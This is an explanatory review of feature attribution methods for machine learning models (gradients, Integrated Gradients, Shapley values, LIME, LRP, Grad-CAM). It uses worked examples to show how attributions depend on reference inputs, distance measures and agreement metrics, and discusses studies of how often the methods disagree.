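# The reliability of feature attribution methods: how results depend on the distance measure and on the network's internals

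## What a feature attribution is and how the three families of method compute one

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine learning model a score for its part in one prediction. The features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. For an image, the scores have the same layout as the pixels, and people view them as a heatmap called an attribution map. Most of the methods in common use date from 2013 to 2017. Researchers designed many of them for neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic with a very large number of learned weights. People can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why a network labeled a particular photograph "gazelle", but they can at least look at a score for each pixel.

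A good attribution can reveal a flaw in a model that its accuracy does not. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. The attribution for one post put its weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had found a shortcut that would fail on other text.

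The many attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and there is seldom a known right answer to check them against. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method depends on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that many of the differences between methods result from those choices.

### The number to explain

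A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns one number, f(x). An attribution is a list of d scores, one for each feature xᵢ.

A classifier returns a number for every class, so computing an attribution requires choosing a class and then choosing between its logit and its probability. The logit is the raw score S(c) that the network's last layer produces for class c. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit to generate images typical of a class, because a procedure that raises the probability of one class can do so by lowering the scores of the others.

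The choice between logit and probability also affects attributions. Suppose a patch of an image leaves the "cat" logit alone and lowers the "dog" logit. The derivative of f with respect to that patch is zero if f is the cat logit and positive if f is the cat probability. The derivative of a probability also shrinks towards zero as the probability nears one, so a very confident prediction can have tiny derivatives everywhere. Sarpong and Commey take f to be the logit, while Ribeiro and colleagues take it to be the probability, so two attributions of the same prediction may be attributions of different numbers.

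### Gradient methods

Gradient methods build their scores from the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The plain version uses the derivative itself:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by a linear approximation: close to x, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the features, and the derivatives are the weights. Computing them takes a single backward pass, with the same machinery used to train the network. Their maps keep only the size of each derivative, taking the largest across the three colour channels, so they don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

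A common variant multiplies by the feature's value:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more capital if it goes into the second investment. If the investments are $100,000 and $1,000, gradient × input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both attributions are correct, but they rank the features in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind local and the second global, though a "global" attribution still explains a single prediction.

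Because of the multiplication, a pixel whose value is zero always scores zero. If black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raise this case in *SmoothGrad* and also warn that some of the sharpness in such maps may come from the photograph itself.

Their own method deals with a different complaint, which is that gradient maps of images look noisy. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a line between two images that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

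SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They settled both numbers by looking at the maps, having no ground truth to settle them with. (Some later descriptions, including the one by Sarpong and Commey, average the absolute values instead. The signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f; the absolute one is not the gradient of any blurred version.)

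A gradient can also be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input x′, an input that stands for "feature absent", such as an all-black image (much of the literature calls it the baseline). It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance covered:

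IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The scores of Integrated Gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

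### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change or remove features and record what happens to the output. They need no derivatives and no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion is the oldest of those in wide use. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), it served to find out whether an image classifier had really located the object or was going by the surroundings: a grey square slides over the image, and the experimenter watches the classifier's output at each position. As a formula,

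occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by its reference value)

The result depends a good deal on the size of the square. When Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one photograph, only the larger squares made the main subject stand out.

Removing one feature at a time has a blind spot. Take f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with zero for "absent". Remove either feature and the other keeps the output at 1, so both score zero, even though the output would be 0 without them. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gets round this by adding the features one by one, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes on arrival:

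Shapleyᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every feature set S that excludes i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. For the max function, each feature contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its average contribution is ½.

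Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values for feature attribution under the name SHAP. They showed that, among attributions that come from a linear function of which features are present, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, including that the scores plus the output with every feature absent add up to the prediction. The theorem applies once v(S) is defined, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone must choose how to replace them. Lundberg and Lee average over values the absent features might have taken; the simplest option is to fill in values from a reference input. The number of feature sets also doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so users nearly always estimate Shapley values from samples instead of computing them exactly.

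LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, switches off random subsets of words or image patches and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

### Propagation methods, and Grad-CAM

The remaining family starts from the output and passes a score back through the network, layer by layer, to the input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes these methods from gradient methods because they do not compute real gradients with the chain rule, although both send values back along the same connections.

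In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron hands its score, its "relevance", to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount neuron i sent to neuron j. Suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and a total input of 2, with 1.5 from one neuron and 0.5 from another. Those two neurons receive relevance 3 and 1. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator so that the fraction does not become very large when the total is near zero. DeepLIFT follows the same scheme but distributes the difference between each neuron's activity on x and its activity on a reference input. Guided backpropagation is closer to the gradient. It runs the ordinary backward pass but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

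The families overlap in some cases. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinear step, and that DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference does too if the network also has no constant terms.

Grad-CAM belongs partly with the gradient methods and partly with the propagation methods. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers keep the spatial arrangement of the picture, and it goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each recording where the network found some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and drops whatever is negative:

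Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

The derivatives are real, but the map covers regions of a hidden layer. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image, so no pixel has a true score of its own. The result also depends on the choice of layer.

### One function, three answers

These methods can disagree even on a function of two variables. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input. If each batch of a recipe takes one cup of flour and one egg, f gives the number of batches a cook can make from x₁ cups of flour and x₂ eggs. A cook with 3 cups and 1 egg can make 1 batch, and a cook with no flour or eggs can't make any.

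The gradient method uses the derivative of f with respect to each input. Near (3, 1), x₂ is the smaller number, so f equals x₂. The derivative is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the attribution is (0, 1). This attribution is useful to a cook deciding which ingredient to buy a little more of, because it shows that extra egg would help and extra flour would not.

Occlusion scores each ingredient by how much the output drops when that ingredient alone is removed. Without flour, f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 1. Without egg, f(3, 0) = 0, also a drop of 1. The attribution is therefore (1, 1). These scores add up to 2, but the full output is only one batch, so occlusion does not have completeness.

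The Shapley values average each ingredient's contribution over the two possible orders. If the flour goes in first, it contributes f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and the egg then contributes f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 1. If the egg goes in first, it contributes f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0, and the flour then contributes 1. The averages are (0.5, 0.5), which is a way to split the credit for the batch when there is no reason to prefer either order.

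Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which consists of the points (3α, α). At every point after the start, the second number is smaller, so the derivatives are 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives (3·0, 1·1) = (0, 1). The two stocks grow from nothing in fixed proportion, and the method credits whichever ingredient is limiting production at each moment, which is always the egg.

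Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method with Shapley values on the same function with the coordinates swapped, and concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". That is fair, since there is no single correct answer. A list of scores that correctly predicted the effect of every removal would have to give flour 1, egg 1, and the two together a total of 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare match the effect of removing every possible group of features only where the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same scores.

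The gradient and Integrated Gradients both give (0, 1) for this function, but they don't match in general. For the product x₁·x₂ at the same point, the gradient is (1, 3), occlusion gives (3, 3), and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (1.5, 1.5). Propagation methods can't be applied to "min" itself, because they need a specific network and many different networks compute it. If the network has only ReLUs and no constant terms, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference both give (0, 1), because they are then equivalent to gradient × input.

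### Why these methods are empirical

All of these methods are empirical, in that they compute the attribution from the values the model returns when run on x and often on some other inputs. They don't rule out different behaviour on inputs nobody ran. At (3, 1), the gradient indicates that f changes only with x₂, which is exactly right while x₂ is the smaller number, but it doesn't indicate that this changes when x₁ becomes smaller. Extrapolating from that gradient to (0.5, 1) gives an output of 1, while the true value is 0.5.

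Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) stated and proved this as a theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They treat an attribution as a simple model g, usually linear, that approximates f over a neighbourhood, which is a weighted set of altered inputs. However well g fits there, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between f and the simple model that best fits it over all inputs. If f is itself a simple model of this kind, the gap is zero and this lower bound is trivial, but deep networks generally are not.

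Completeness does not help with this, because it is a mathematical guarantee about only two points, x and x′, and does not constrain how the model behaves anywhere else. Scores computed from a few hundred samples or integration steps are also only estimates of the quantity in the formula.

### Faithfulness, robustness, agreement and plausibility

People praise attributions for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

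Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model's output actually depends on. It is the property most users want and the hardest to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the data. Faithfulness also depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer, since (0, 1) and (1, 1) are both faithful accounts of the recipe.

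Robustness is how little the attribution changes when the input or the model changes in a way that barely affects the prediction. A common formal version for inputs requires the difference between two attributions to be at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. A method can be robust without being faithful, or faithful without being robust. When the recipe changes from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1), the output only falls from 1 to 0.99, but the gradient changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The gradient is right both times, because the scarce ingredient has changed. A method that returned the same attribution for every input would be perfectly robust but useless.

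Agreement between two attribution methods can help confirm their results only if the methods are independent. On a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP and gradient × input agree on every image because they are the same formula.

Plausibility, or whether an attribution looks right to a human viewer, has strongly influenced which methods people use. Ancona and colleagues point out that judging maps by eye favours methods that show people what they expected over methods that may be closer to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an edge detector, which has no access to the model or its training data, produces output very similar to the maps from some attribution methods. People can just as easily reject a correct map because it looks wrong. The newsgroup attribution was valuable precisely because it was implausible. Similarly,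 a map that highlights the leaf under a butterfly looks like a failure, but the classifier may well be using the leaf.

### Where a distance enters

Several of these methods and properties depend on a measure of distance between two things, and there are three different pairs.

One distance, between inputs, determines which altered inputs count as near x, and so which part of the model's behaviour the attribution describes. LIME uses this distance explicitly, giving altered inputs less weight the farther they are from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. SmoothGrad sets the distance implicitly through the noise level σ. For the min function at the point (3, 1), changing only σ changes the attribution. A very small σ gives (0, 1), the plain gradient. With σ = 1, x₁ is the smaller number in about 8% of the noisy copies,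 and the result is roughly (0.08, 0.92). With σ = 3, it is roughly (0.32, 0.68).

Another distance is the one between the model's output and the output of its simple approximation. Fitting a linear model means minimising its total error, which can be measured in more than one way. In the recipe example, the output is 0 with no ingredients, 0 with flour only, 0 with egg only and 1 with both. Suppose all four cases count equally. Minimising the squared errors then gives a single best fit, with coefficients (0.5, 0.5). If the absolute errors are minimised instead, (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) tie for best, each with a suitable constant. Han and colleagues show that eight methods, among them LIME, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, are all local approximations that differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error, which for the gradient methods compares slopes instead of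 outputs. Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM are not among the methods this framework covers, so those two settings alone cannot explain a difference between one of them and LIME.

The last is the distance between two attributions, which is needed to judge whether two methods agree or whether one method is robust. Adebayo and colleagues use several measures of agreement, including rank correlation, computed with and without the signs of the scores, and an index of how similar two images look. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, since an attribution and its exact negative have a rank correlation of 1 if the signs are ignored and -1 if they are kept. Rankings also leave out the size of the differences between scores. The scores (10, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 1) have identical rankings, though the top feature holds 77% of the total in the first and 50% in the second.

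## How much attribution methods disagree, and how disagreement is measured

Two attributions of the same prediction almost never have identical values, so anyone who measures disagreement has to decide which differences count. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists who use attributions in their work at three American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. They recruited participants through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the 84% figure applies to specialists, who probably compare methods more than most people do.

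Almost none of the interviewees compared the scores themselves, and all but one said that raw scores from different methods, such as LIME's coefficients and SHAP's Shapley values, are not comparable. They compared which features ranked highest, usually the top 5 to 10. Most (19 people) also checked whether those features pushed the prediction up or down. One interviewee had seen an attribution in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. Eighteen compared the order of the top features, and 16 compared the order of two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

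### Measures for lists of scores

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. If no scores tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ δᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

where δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and d is the number of features. The result runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. The ranks can come from the scores as they stand or from their absolute values. That is why an attribution and its exact negative can get either extreme. With signs, the features rank 1, 3, 2 in (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) and 3, 1, 2 in its negative, so the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. Without signs, they rank 1, 2, 3 in both lists and ρ = 1.

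Top-k overlap covers only the part of the list that most people read:

top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of top features, those with the largest absolute scores, that two attributions have in common. They add three stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. They also use pairwise rank agreement, the share of all feature pairs that the two attributions put in the same order.

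Cosine similarity uses the sizes of the scores as well, and ignores only their overall scale:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

For k = 2, the table compares the scores (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) with their negatives and with a list that swaps the sizes of the top two scores.

| Measure | Compared with (−0.5, 0.4, −0.1) | Compared with (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, signs kept | −1 | 1 |
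| Rank correlation, signs ignored | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, signs ignored | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 sign agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine | −1 | 0.98 |

The negative is closer to the original by three of these measures, the swapped list is closer by three others, and they tie on the remaining two. So a report that two methods "agree" means little unless it names the measure.

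Rank agreement is especially strict. Suppose two methods pick the same 11 words as most important and order them the same way, except that one method puts the other's eleventh word first. Every word then has a different position, so rank agreement is 0, although top-11 overlap is 1 and the rank correlation of the 11 words is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which would give 0.83 here.

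Each measure also has its own chance level. Two random rankings of d features have an expected top-k overlap of k/d. With the top 5 of 7 features, that is 0.71, and the overlap can't fall below 0.6 because each ranking leaves out only two features. The expected rank agreement in the same case is 1/7, or 0.14.

### Measures for images

All of these measures treat pixels as unrelated features. Suppose the ten top-scoring pixels of a map form a vertical line one pixel wide. If the map moves one pixel to the right, top-10 overlap falls from 1 to 0, though few viewers would notice the change. If the top 100 pixels instead form a 10 × 10 square, the same move reduces top-100 overlap only to 0.9.

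Two measures from image processing compare small areas instead of single pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a window over both maps and computes, at each position,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two maps inside the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical maps, but noise can lower it sharply.

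The other measure correlates histograms of gradients. Here, gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not derivatives of the model. The measure divides each map into cells, counts the edges in each direction within each cell, and correlates the two sets of counts. Moving an edge by one pixel inside a cell barely changes the counts.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, keep top-k overlap but add a tolerance for position. Let S and T be the sets of top-k pixels in two maps, and let N(S) be all the pixels within w steps of a pixel in S, counting diagonal steps. Their locality-sensitive measures, which they call LENS, are

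LENS precision = |S ∩ N(T)| / k

LENS recall = |N(S) ∩ T| / k

With w = 0, both equal the ordinary overlap. With w = 1, the line that moved by one pixel scores 1. A matching version of rank correlation first averages each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores.

Kamath and colleagues developed these measures to study robustness, but the formulas work just as well for comparing two methods on one image. One of their examples compares the Integrated Gradients map of a flower photograph with the map of a copy slightly altered to disturb the attribution. The top 1,000 pixels of the two maps have an overlap of 0.14. LENS recall is 0.25 with w = 1 and 0.40 with w = 2. When they also require the 1,000 pixels to be spread out, by skipping any pixel too close to one already chosen, recall with w = 2 rises to 0.95.

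Part of that rise is automatic. Kamath and colleagues prove that a wider tolerance can never lower these measures, and it also raises the score expected by chance. With w = 2, the windows around 1,000 spread-out pixels can cover up to 25,000 pixels, about half of a 224 × 224 image. A map with randomly placed top pixels could then score about 0.5, compared with about 0.02 for ordinary overlap.

The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. When Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient looked the most stable of three methods by top-k overlap, scoring 0.38 to DeepLIFT's 0.29 and Integrated Gradients' 0.26. With spread-out pixels and a tolerance of three, the gradient scored lowest at 0.83, just behind Integrated Gradients at 0.84 and DeepLIFT at 0.85.

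To show that the tolerance matches human judgment, Kamath and colleagues report a survey in which 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with ordinary overlap. This is weak evidence because they counted a response for LENS if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the map of the altered image. Only a preference for the original map counted for ordinary overlap. The better argument for a tolerance is that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but this doesn't apply to the columns of a table, which have no neighbours.

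### Measured agreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from samples), the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found. They call a disagreement non-trivial when rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75.

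Two of the four datasets are tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with a label for high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On a neural network for the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders.

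The methods fell into two groups. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The methods in the second pair multiply by the feature's value or by its distance from the reference input, and those in the first pair do not. The same split appears even in a linear model like the earlier investment example, where SmoothGrad would match the gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference would match gradient × input.

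Disagreement on the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement on a logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods have more ways to be wrong. They also found somewhat more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and suspected that this was because German Credit has more features. But when they extended the comparison to tables with up to 128 features, overall disagreement changed little. The main exception was the 128-feature table, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a much lower rank correlation with the other methods.

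The methods disagreed more on text, where a recurrent neural network classified news sentences from four topic areas. Here k was 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement counts only the top words that both methods put in the same position, so a low value does not show that the methods picked different words, although Krishna and colleagues read it as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with an expected 25% for random rankings. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.11.

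On ImageNet photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the picture, such as the outline of an object, and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a top-k overlap of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored single pixels and hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain the contrast, but the comparison changes the methods along with the features, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, since both fit a weighted linear model to the effects of removing regions. It is also unclear from the paper's definition whether rank correlation keeps the signs of the scores, which can matter a great deal when one method multiplies by the pixel value and the other does not.

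Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement when they used looser measures, but still a good deal. All of these comparisons use the same model, but a single method can also give different attributions for two equally accurate models.

### How people choose between conflicting attributions

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Nearly half had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. This isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in general, because Krishna and colleagues picked the examples. Their main text says they chose examples with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose, for each pair of methods, the defendant with the highest rank correlation, which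 would favor examples with low disagreement.

Participants who saw a disagreement then said which attribution they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third appealed to intuition about which features ought to matter, and 23% were essentially that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. Only the appeals to intuition depended on the attributions shown, and those are judgments of plausibility. When gradient × input put all the weight on age and race, one participant drew the more useful conclusion that the data might be biased.

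Krishna and colleagues also asked how people handled disagreement in their own work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered it. Seven of those 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best software documentation. Five had no way to decide, and one of them hoped that researchers would "provide some guidance". The other two checked the attributions using a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, is therefore 12 of 14 people. The sample is small, but nothing in the interviews suggests that most users in a larger one would apply a principled test.

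### Whether the methods should agree at all

Methods that compute different quantities need not return the same scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attributions conflict, the choice is between the mathematical properties that each method satisfies, so it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution is correct.

Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose a loan model adds 2 × income to an applicant's score, where income is the number of standard deviations above the average. For an applicant one standard deviation below the average, the gradient for income is +2 and gradient × input is −2. The gradient shows that more income would raise the score, while gradient × input shows that this applicant's income gives a lower score than an average income would. Most of the data scientists in the interviews would still have called this a disagreement.

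The reply is that people use the methods as if they were interchangeable. The interviewees ran several methods on one prediction and expected the same top features in the same order, even though nearly all of them knew that the scores were not comparable. The study participants saw each method's output in the same kind of bar chart, with one bar per feature, and many chose between the charts for reasons unrelated to what the bars measured. A few said that the choice depended on the purpose, such as comparing a defendant with a baseline person or understanding how the model behaves on inputs close to that defendant's.

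There is no mathematical reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree, but a user who doesn't know what a method computes can still draw a false conclusion from a correct attribution. Krishna and colleagues suggest first deciding what the explanation is for and then choosing the method that best serves that purpose, which would prevent many of these conflicts. Two estimates of the same quantity, however, should agree. If two KernelSHAP runs with identical settings rank the features differently, at least one of them used too few samples. Telling a legitimate difference from an error requires working out how large the difference should be.

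### Interactions and dependent features

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreements between methods that remove features to two causes, interaction and dependence. Interaction means that the effect of a feature in the model depends on the value of another feature. Dependence means that the values of two features are related in the data.

Interactions between features can make methods disagree because the methods add a feature at different points. If v(S) is again the output when only the features in S are present, a method can score feature i by adding it first, v({i}) − v(∅), or last, v(all) − v(all except i). Occlusion adds it last, and Shapley values average over every order. In the recipe example, adding each ingredient first would give (0, 0), while occlusion gives (1, 1) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). Herbinger and colleagues prove that, if two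 methods fill in missing features the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it, so the scores are identical when there are no interactions.

Dependence between features matters because a method has to replace the missing features. It can draw replacements from the whole dataset (marginal sampling) or only from values that fit the features still present (conditional sampling). The two approaches can give different results only when the features are dependent.

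Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both causes with the model

f = 3·x₁·x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄

In their data, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, x₁ averages zero, and x₄ varies around the value of x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), x₁ scores 0 if it is added first, 3 if it is added last, and 1.5 as a Shapley value, because it interacts with x₂.

The model sums the terms for x₃ and x₄ with no interaction between them, but the two features are dependent in the data. With marginal sampling, x₃ scores 1 and x₄ scores 2 when each is added first. With conditional sampling, knowing that x₃ = 1 also raises the expected value of x₄ from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the output, so x₃ scores 3. By the same reasoning, x₄ scores about 2.76. The two kinds of sampling therefore rank x₃ and x₄ in opposite orders.

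GRANITE is a procedure for reducing such disagreements. It divides the data into regions with a small decision tree, choosing each split to make two given methods agree as closely as possible. In the example, splitting on x₂ removes the interaction. Wherever x₂ = 1, the model is 3·x₁ + x₃ + 2·x₄, so x₁ gets the same score whether it is added first or last. Splitting on x₃ removes the dependence in the same way.

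Herbinger and colleagues tested the procedure on hourly bicycle rentals in the Capital Bikeshare system, using three types of model. For attributions of individual predictions, a tree with three levels of splits reduced the disagreement due to interactions to 3 to 4% of its original size. A separate tree reduced the disagreement due to dependence to 11 to 16% of its original size. The two original sizes may differ, so these percentages do not show which cause was larger to begin with. The splits for interactions were easy to interpret. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so an attribution that averaged over both kinds of day hid the effect of the hour.

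The agreement comes partly from changing what each prediction is compared with. Within a region, an attribution compares a Tuesday morning with other working days instead of with the whole dataset. That may well be the better comparison, but agreement between two methods does not make them more faithful to the model. When effects change smoothly, the tree may also need too many regions for anyone to interpret. The theory covers only methods that remove features, so it does not explain the gap between the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the COMPAS data.

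## How the distance between inputs changes the answer

A single attribution method can also give different attributions for the same prediction if the user changes what counts as close to the original input. This is easy to study in LIME because it has an explicit setting, the kernel width, that controls how quickly an altered input's weight falls with distance from the original.

### LIME step by step

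For text and images, LIME represents each altered input as a list z of ones and zeros, with one entry for each word or image region. A 1 keeps the word or region, and a 0 replaces it with something neutral, such as a patch of flat colour. LIME draws many such lists at random, runs the model on the corresponding inputs, and fits its weighted linear model to the outputs. The weight of each list depends on its distance from the list of all ones, which represents the original input.

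If k of the d features are present, the cosine distance from the all-ones list is 1 − √(k/d). It runs from 0 when everything is present to 1 when nothing is. The weight comes from an exponential kernel, which Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write as

w(z) = exp(−(1 − √(k/d))² / σ²)

where σ is the kernel width. The fit then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

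Σ w(z) · (f(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)²

and β₁ to β_d are the attribution. This distance only reflects how many features are missing. A photograph without the dog's face is exactly as far from the original as one that lacks the same number of patches of grass.

Published descriptions of the default kernel widths differ. Lin and colleagues list σ² = 0.25 for images, 25 for text and 0.75·√d for tables, while *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the default for tables as σ = 0.75. Some papers also change the formula. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), for example, divides the squared distance by the width itself instead of by its square. A reported "kernel width of 0.25" could therefore mean either of two neighbourhoods, and the choice can determine which feature ranks highest.

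### Wide and narrow kernels

As σ grows, every weight approaches 1 and distance stops mattering. The fit then returns Banzhaf values, a relative of Shapley values. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average contribution over all sets of the other features, with every set counting equally:

Banzhafᵢ = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

As σ shrinks towards zero, the weights fall so quickly with distance that only the original input and the d inputs with one missing feature affect the fit noticeably. A linear model with a constant term has d + 1 coefficients, so it can fit those d + 1 points exactly. Each feature's coefficient is then the drop in output from removing that feature alone, which is the leave-one-out score that occlusion computes.

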